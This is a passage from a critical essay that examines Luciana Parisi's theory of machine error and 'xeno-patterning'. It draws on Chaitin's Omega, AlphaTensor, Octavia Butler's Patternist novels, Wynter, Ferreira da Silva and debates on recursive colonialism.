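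The mathematician Gregory Chaitin turned this result into a number. Imagine choosing a program by tossing a coin for each of its bits, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. Chaitin's Omega is the probability that the program halts:

Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that halt,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. In a toy language where the only programs that halt are 0 and 110, Omega would be 1/2 + 1/8, or 0.625. In a real programming language nobody can complete the sum, because that would require knowing which programs halt. Omega still has a definite value. A note in the journal Inference describes each of its bits as "both totally random and mathematically well-determined".

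This number is one of the blind spots that Bunz had in mind, but Parisi gives it much more importance. In *Instrumental Reason, Algorithmic Capitalism, and the Incomputable*, Parisi (2015) argues that Turing treated the incomputable as the point where computation stopped, while Chaitin placed it inside computation. In her account, randomness "infects" the rules, and a machine's results can exceed anything in its instructions. She attributes to Chaitin the view that in every computation "the output is always greater than the input", and *Critical Computation* repeats the point.

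This is mistaken as a statement about computers. A program that adds two long numbers returns less than it received. A longer output need not contain more information in Chaitin's sense, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A few lines of code can print a million digits of π, so those lines fully describe the digits. In general, a program's output cannot contain more of this information than the program and its input together, apart from a small fixed amount. Chaitin's theory therefore limits what computation can add, which is nearly the opposite of what Parisi concludes from it. She also describes Omega as the probability that "this number is infinite", which is not Chaitin's definition.

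### From the incomputable to the fallible

Even if Parisi were right about Chaitin, it would not follow that neural networks err because of the incomputable. A trained network that classifies a photograph performs a fixed number of multiplications and additions and then stops, so the halting problem does not arise. With the same weights and the same photograph, it gives the same answer. Anyone who had both and enough time could work out a mistake in advance by hand. Even when a chatbot picks its words at random, the random numbers usually come from another ordinary program. If a network trained only on red apples calls a green one a pear, the cause is its training data. Other errors come from wrong labels, a network too small for its task, or training that ended in a poor set of weights.

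A better argument for step 3 does not need Chaitin. A finite set of examples always fits more than one rule. Given the numbers 2, 4, 8, a learner might assume that each number is double the last and predict 16. But the formula n² − n + 2 also gives 2, 4 and 8 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and its next value is 14. The three examples don't show which rule is right. The same problem arises for a network trained on a billion examples wherever it has to go beyond them. Its errors are thus indeterminate in the modest sense that the training data cannot rule them out, and this seems to be all that step 3 requires. Parisi comes close to this argument when she ties hypothesis to missing information, but incomputability adds little support to it.

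The incomputable refutes one version of the master pattern. No computer program can literally "know it all," since none can calculate Omega or settle every halting question. But this does not refute Kurzweil or Bostrom, because a machine could transform or dominate the world without knowing every bit of Omega.

Parisi cites *Interactive Computation* (2006), which might offer another way to reconnect error with openness. In it, Dina Goldin, Scott Smolka and Peter Wegner argue that Turing's model, in which a machine takes an input, computes and returns an output, leaves out systems that interact with the world while they run. A recommendation program influences what people watch, and what they watch becomes its next input. Even if every step is computable, nobody can derive the whole history from the program, because part of it depends on the viewers. This is a fair reply to the pencil-and-paper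 objection, which was about one photograph and one fixed set of weights.

This places the source of unpredictability outside the system, but Parisi claimed that fallibility defies the master pattern "from within the system". She had already rejected this route in 2015, when she described the interactive paradigm as only semi-dynamic and as the working method of contemporary capitalism, which uses people's responses to anticipate the next ones. She wanted a source of novelty inside computation so that she would not have to depend on interaction.

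### Whether error resists the pattern

Even if errors are always possible, they may help the master pattern more than they hinder it. In training, each mistake that the program detects is used to make the system fit its target a little better. Parisi comes close to making this objection herself in *Critical Computation*, where she observes that later cybernetics fed errors, malfunctions and breakdowns back into a model of optimisation, and into capital's way of governing what it cannot predict. She does not explain why the errors of neural networks would not be used in the same way. She would probably answer that abduction preserves error whereas optimisation removes it, but the networks in her abstract are optimisers.

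Bostrom's argument raises a different difficulty because it requires a very capable system, not an infallible one. AlphaGo lost the fourth game against Lee Sedol after a blunder but won the match 4–1. A system could likewise be wrong about many things and still outplan its opponents. Fallibility may even make matters worse, since one of Bostrom's main worries is that engineers will give a powerful system the wrong goal and that it will pursue that goal very well. Parisi's conclusion that no pattern is final is compatible with all of this, since a future can be open in her sense and still go badly for the people in it.

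The argument about error does not refute Parisi's more hopeful claim, that machines trying to predict the unknown can reach ideas nobody has had. The evidence for that claim has become much stronger since 2019. An early example is the multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two grids with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Applying it twice multiplies four-by-four grids with 7 × 7 = 49. Half a century later AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program that grew out of AlphaZero, found a way to do this with 47, in arithmetic whose only numbers are 0 and 1. Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues, who built the program, describe in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022) how it learned to search a space of methods far too large to go through one by one. Unlike Inoue's program, then,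 it did not simply list the possibilities.

This is close to what Parisi hoped for, except that the result is final. Once somebody has multiplied out the 47 products and checked that they give the right answer, no later trial can overturn the method, though another method may need fewer steps. Fallible guessing led to an infallible method because mathematics provides an exact test at the end.

Much research has no test like AlphaTensor's, which was to count multiplications. A system asked for a new theory or a new reading of a text may get no clear signal that it has gone wrong. It might then reuse existing ideas, or rate its own output above something better. Such a system could make many errors without producing anything new, because it has no reason to try again if it rates its first attempt as good enough.

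## Octavia Butler's Mary and the politics of the alien

Parisi's literary example also begins with a long process of trial and error. Doro, in Butler's *Mind of My Mind* (1977), is about four thousand years old and survives by moving from body to body, killing each person he moves into. He finds people with psychic gifts the most satisfying, so he has spent most of his life breeding them with one another. Many of the telepaths he produces cannot shut out other people's pain, and some kill one another in madness.

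Mary is one of Doro's daughters, a young biracial woman from a poor part of Forsyth, California. When her telepathy matures, her mind involuntarily links to six other telepaths, and none of them can undo the link. She calls it the Pattern. Within two years she has drawn in about fifteen hundred more people. Doro thinks she has become too powerful and orders her to stop, though stopping would destroy her mind. He then tries to take her body. Mary pulls him into the Pattern, uses the strength of everyone in it, and consumes him. Some of the weaker members die in the fight.

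### Who "the Patternist" is

In her abstract, Parisi uses Mary's story to show how an "intuitive patterning" can form in an alien way. Mary also has alien image-models that could replace "the transcendental schema of the Patternist". This phrase is confusing because Butler's Patternists are the people in Mary's Pattern. If Mary's image-models replace the Patternist's schema, the Patternist should be someone else, most obviously Doro.

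Parisi most likely means Doro by "the Patternist", though this doesn't match the novel. In her half of Parisi and Goodman, she writes that Doro "keeps the pattern" as a transcendental intuition, and she uses "Patternists" for his victims as well as for Mary's community. In the novel, Doro has no such pattern. The passage Parisi chose as her epigraph mentions "the Pattern's first year of existence", and that year begins with Mary.

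On this reading, Doro's schema is the rule he applies before a child is born to decide whom to make and for what purpose. Mary's intuitive patterning is her first, unplanned grasp of the six minds. Parisi explains it through Sellars's "sheer receptivity", which here means openness to the world's noise. Everhart (2016) notes in *Crises of In/humanity* that the six at first feel the link as a leash and accept it only once it has a name, which fits this account well. The image-model is what Parisi calls "an artificial vision of a world without Doro", a counterfactual in the ordinary sense.

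The step from Mary to machines is weaker. Parisi's example is a picture of a cat with elephant skin. She thinks a network that follows texture instead of shape arrives at objects that fit no existing category. She seems to have in mind an experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who laid elephant skin over the outline of a cat and showed the result to a standard network. The network classified it as "Indian elephant", one of the thousand categories it had learned. So it applied an existing concept to a strange object that people had made.

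### One master after another

The novel fits the phrase "from within the system" well, since Mary owes her power to Doro's breeding. *Bred to Be Superhuman* (Canavan, 2013) adds that Mary gathers her first followers from Doro's failed experiments, a detail that helps Parisi more than any she mentions herself. Doro used to kill such people, until his companion Anyanwu, called Emma in this book, made him promise to let them live. Unlike the errors in a network's training, his failures were people who survived and eventually helped to destroy him.

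Everhart, however, describes Mary as a "complete" version of Doro and the fulfilment of his dream of an empire under one person's control, so Mary herself was not an error. Read this way, the novel is closer to Bostrom's worry than to Parisi's hope, because Doro breeds for power, succeeds, and cannot control the result.

Mary's people then do to others much of what Doro did to them. They can control ordinary humans, whom they call "mutes", and make them believe they are acting by choice. Emma tells Doro that the word is equivalent to a racist slur. Everhart concludes that Mary fights for a world in which she is one of the owners rather than one of the owned. Canavan, who is harsher, quotes the killing of Doro ("She consumed him slowly, drinking in his terror and his life") and calls Mary another vampire, with the other Patternists as her instruments. He also reports the critic Sandra Govan's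 opposite view that Mary wins because she is "the symbiont, not the vampire". Govan has a point about the telepaths, whose gifts had mostly made them miserable until Mary brought them together, but her argument doesn't justify how the mutes are treated.

Butler had already shown the outcome in *Patternmaster* (1976), set many generations later, where telepaths keep ordinary people as slaves and heirs kill one another to become Patternmaster. The current holder of the title can easily jolt several thousand minds awake. Parisi's "master pattern" may well be this title reversed, but in Butler it belongs to Mary and her successors, not to Doro. Butler told interviewers that Mary is "not a good person" and would not survive if she were, and that the Patternists "had a bad teacher".

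Parisi recognizes the problem in her 2021 text, saying that Mary's power remains entangled with Doro's. She adds that to keep growing, Mary has to give up total control and let in thoughts she did not choose, so that her own patterns "could eventually be overtaken by dispossessed and heretical rules". Mary's rule would then be temporary, which fits the claim that no pattern is final. But *Patternmaster* gives this little support, because by then the form of rule has stayed the same through many changes of ruler. The mutes are in the worst position to overtake it, because they are not in the Pattern at all.

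### Lilith's way out

In 2016, Majaca and Parisi wrote about a different heroine, Lilith, who wakes among the Oankali centuries after a nuclear war. The Oankali are an alien species that collects genes, and they want her to mother children who are part human and part Oankali. Like Mary, she is part of someone else's breeding plan. Majaca and Parisi write that she "embraces her abduction", playing on two meanings of the word: kidnapping, and Peirce's term for inferring a hypothesis. She accepts that the Oankali use her as an instrument, and she reasons from that position towards a kind of subject that nobody could have worked out beforehand, which Majaca and Parisi call "the incomputable subject".

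Lilith is the better example in one respect, because she doesn't come to own anybody, whereas Mary takes her master's place. But "embraces" is too strong. In *Dawn* (1987), the first volume of the trilogy, an Oankali makes Lilith pregnant without asking, and she still hopes that the other humans will learn what they can and run. The Oankali also get the children they wanted, so Lilith doesn't break their plan as Mary breaks her master's.

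Majaca and Parisi also warned against celebrating error for its own sake, which they thought could lead only to "depoliticized, naive triumphalism". In a note on the *Matrix* films, they asked whether the hero, who is an error in the system, is fatal to it or "entirely anticipated". Parisi relies much more on error in 2019, so she faces the same question. Mary is an odd case because Doro had anticipated someone like her for centuries, and she was still fatal to him.

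### Who counts as human

So far "alien" has meant little more than unplanned or unfamiliar. It gets a political meaning from three works in the bibliography of "Xeno-Patterning", two by the Jamaican writer and philosopher Sylvia Wynter and one by the Brazilian philosopher Denise Ferreira da Silva.

Wynter argues, as Everhart explains, that Europeans presented one version of the human, which she calls "Man", as the whole of humanity. Man first took shape in the Renaissance, when the rational citizen began to replace the Christian as the model. After 1492, colonisers used this model to justify seizing land and enslaving people they judged less rational. A second version came with modern biology, when naturalists began to describe a racial hierarchy as a fact of nature. Linnaeus, who founded biological classification, held that laws govern Europeans while caprice governs Africans. Wynter describes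 being human as something people do, and thinks they live by their origin stories as well as their biology. A different story could therefore change what being human involves.

This gives the master pattern a history. In Kant's terms, colonial Europe could be said to have had a schema for "human" that included some people and excluded others before Europeans had met them. The comparison is a reconstruction, but it would explain why Parisi attributes a transcendental schema to a man who breeds people.

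Ferreira da Silva takes the argument further in *Toward a Global Idea of Race* (2007). Modern philosophers describe the subject as self-determining, meaning that it acts from its own reason. She argues that this picture depends on a contrast with people supposedly determined by outside forces, and that the science of race supplied the contrast. If she is right, counting more people as self-determining would not be enough to repair the category, because it depends on excluding someone.

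Doro makes these ideas harder to match to the novel. Parisi treats him as a figure for colonial capital, and Canavan likewise finds little difference between his breeding programme and that of American slave-owners. But Doro was born in Nubia, and an Egyptian army invaded his homeland. When Mary suggests that being Nubian makes him black, he replies that he is not black, white or yellow, because he isn't human. He places himself outside race and treats everyone else as breeding stock. In this he resembles Wynter's Man, the standard that is supposedly no particular kind of human.

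Parisi extends the argument to machines in *Black Feminist Tools, Critique, and Techno-poethics* (Parisi and Ferreira da Silva, 2021). She draws on Louis Chude-Sokei, who studied how nineteenth-century writers compared enslaved people with machines. These writers claimed that both could carry out tasks and imitate choices but could not originate an idea. Parisi finds the same judgement in the view that AI does not know what it is doing. "Alien" can then refer to whoever does a society's work without counting as a thinker. This meaning is more definite than "unfamiliar", and it partly avoids the danger that Trafford and Wolfendale saw in appeals to alien forces.

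The comparison has a serious limit. Racist writers were wrong to deny that enslaved people could think, and enslaved people suffered from that denial, but this does not show that it is wrong to deny that a machine can think. That depends on evidence about the machine. Ferreira da Silva is also somewhat cautious in her response to Parisi. She warns that modern thought can "sneak in" and restore its old oppositions, so the attack on them has to be constant.

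### The people behind the machine

In *The Nooscope manifested*, Pasquinelli and Joler (2020) want to drop the idea of AI as alien altogether. They argue that talk of "alien minds" hides two real forms of alienation: technology companies are gaining geopolitical independence, and the work of the people who make AI possible is becoming invisible. They prefer to call machine learning an instrument, like a telescope, that finds patterns in more data than people could survey.

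Their main example is ImageNet, the set of labelled photographs behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who started the project, had millions of pictures downloaded from the web and took the labels from an existing database of words. Online workers then matched labels to pictures for a few cents a task, at hundreds of pictures a minute. One of the categories was "failure, loser, nonstarter, unsuccessful person". If a network trained on these photographs has a concept of a person, much of that concept comes from those workers and from whoever compiled the words.

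Pasquinelli and Joler also list "the undetection of the new" as a fault of machine learning. That is hard to defend as a general claim after programs such as AlphaTensor, but the point about labour does not depend on it.

In Allegra Lab's *Wild Computing* (2024), Aníbal Arregui questions Parisi's "alien subject". He asks how an algorithm that people made becomes alien "by the magic of computation", and how neural networks could offer a way out of colonial and patriarchal power while a few technology magnates own them. He adds that colonisers used to call other peoples alien and wild to justify ruling them. Alienness is now admired, he argues, at least in machines, but a tiny group still decides what counts as alien and what counts as civilised. Arregui makes Parisi sound more confident than she is, since she conceded that it was too early to call machines subjects in the full sense.

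Parisi answers part of this in her own texts. In 2021 she wrote that technology corporations already own the labour of the people "hidden in the loop" who train and correct AI, and she compared this arrangement to Doro's, so her use of the alien does not hide these workers. She would also object to the word "instrument", because she thinks that critics who see the machine only as a tool repeat the division between master and slave. Majaca and Parisi had already insisted that people should not leave the "alien logic" of computation to the systems of prediction and control that now use it.

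Parisi says less about ownership. In her work with Goodman, she describes companies that try to remove errors from machine vision so that they no longer need people to correct it. She grants that even the random patterns left over "continue to be part of SF Capital", the critic Mark Fisher's term for capital that profits from fictions about the future. An alien pattern can therefore be company property like any other. Mary freed herself from Doro by killing him, but a network normally runs on its owner's computers, and even if it ran outside its owner's control, the people who labelled its pictures would gain nothing.

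### From error to noise

Parisi developed the political side with Ezekiel Dixon-Román, who writes on race, education and technology, beginning with "Recursive Colonialism and Cosmo-Computation" (2020). A recursive process uses its own results as its next input. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past policing led to 60 arrests in one and 40 in the other. If a program divides patrols in that proportion, and arrests rise in proportion to patrols, next year's arrests will again split 60 to 40, and the program will appear to have been right. Colonial categories can return in a similar way with each round of data, even though nobody enters them again. A 2021 issue of e-flux, which includes both of Parisi's dialogues from that year, opened with an editorial on "Recursive Colonialisms" by a group called the Critical Computation Bureau.

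In her dialogue with Ferreira da Silva, Parisi compares recursion to an electronic circuit in which noise enters along with the signal. She also brings back her term "xenopatterning," which now lies "beside the function" and recomposes noise into propositions. In 2019, by contrast, the new patterns came from the network's own trial and error.

Noise has less effect on its own than this suggests. If a channel flips one bit in ten at random, sending every bit three times and having the receiver go with the majority cuts the error rate from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that better codes can make errors as rare as one likes without removing the noise, provided the sender stays below a certain rate.

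In the abstract of *Cosmocomputation and Negpoethics* (2025), Dixon-Román and Parisi turn from an epistemology of noise to a politics of it. Roughly, they move from what a system cannot predict to whom it treats as a disturbance and what happens to those people. They see contingency as the mark of a continuous rebellion by dispossessed people, which recursive systems have to tame. "Negpoethics" is their contraction of "negative-political-ethics". They also doubt that technodiversity, the philosopher Yuk Hui's term for a world with many different technical traditions, would be enough to break with a logic of war and extraction. On this point they are more radical than Parisi's critic Arregui, who had endorsed technodiversity nine months earlier.

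This revises Parisi's 2019 position, which was that fallibility itself constantly defies the master pattern. By 2025 she holds that the unexpected has a function inside recursive systems, and so concedes much of the objection that training turns errors into improvements. She still thinks the system never closes, since noise "is always there and cannot be canceled out", but she now bases this more on human resistance than on program errors.

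The new reason suits Butler's novel better than the old one. Mary wins because she can draw on about fifteen hundred people, many of whom Doro would once have killed as failures. But her people were dispossessed too, and they then dispossessed the mutes, so a politics of noise also needs an account of what the rebels do after they win.
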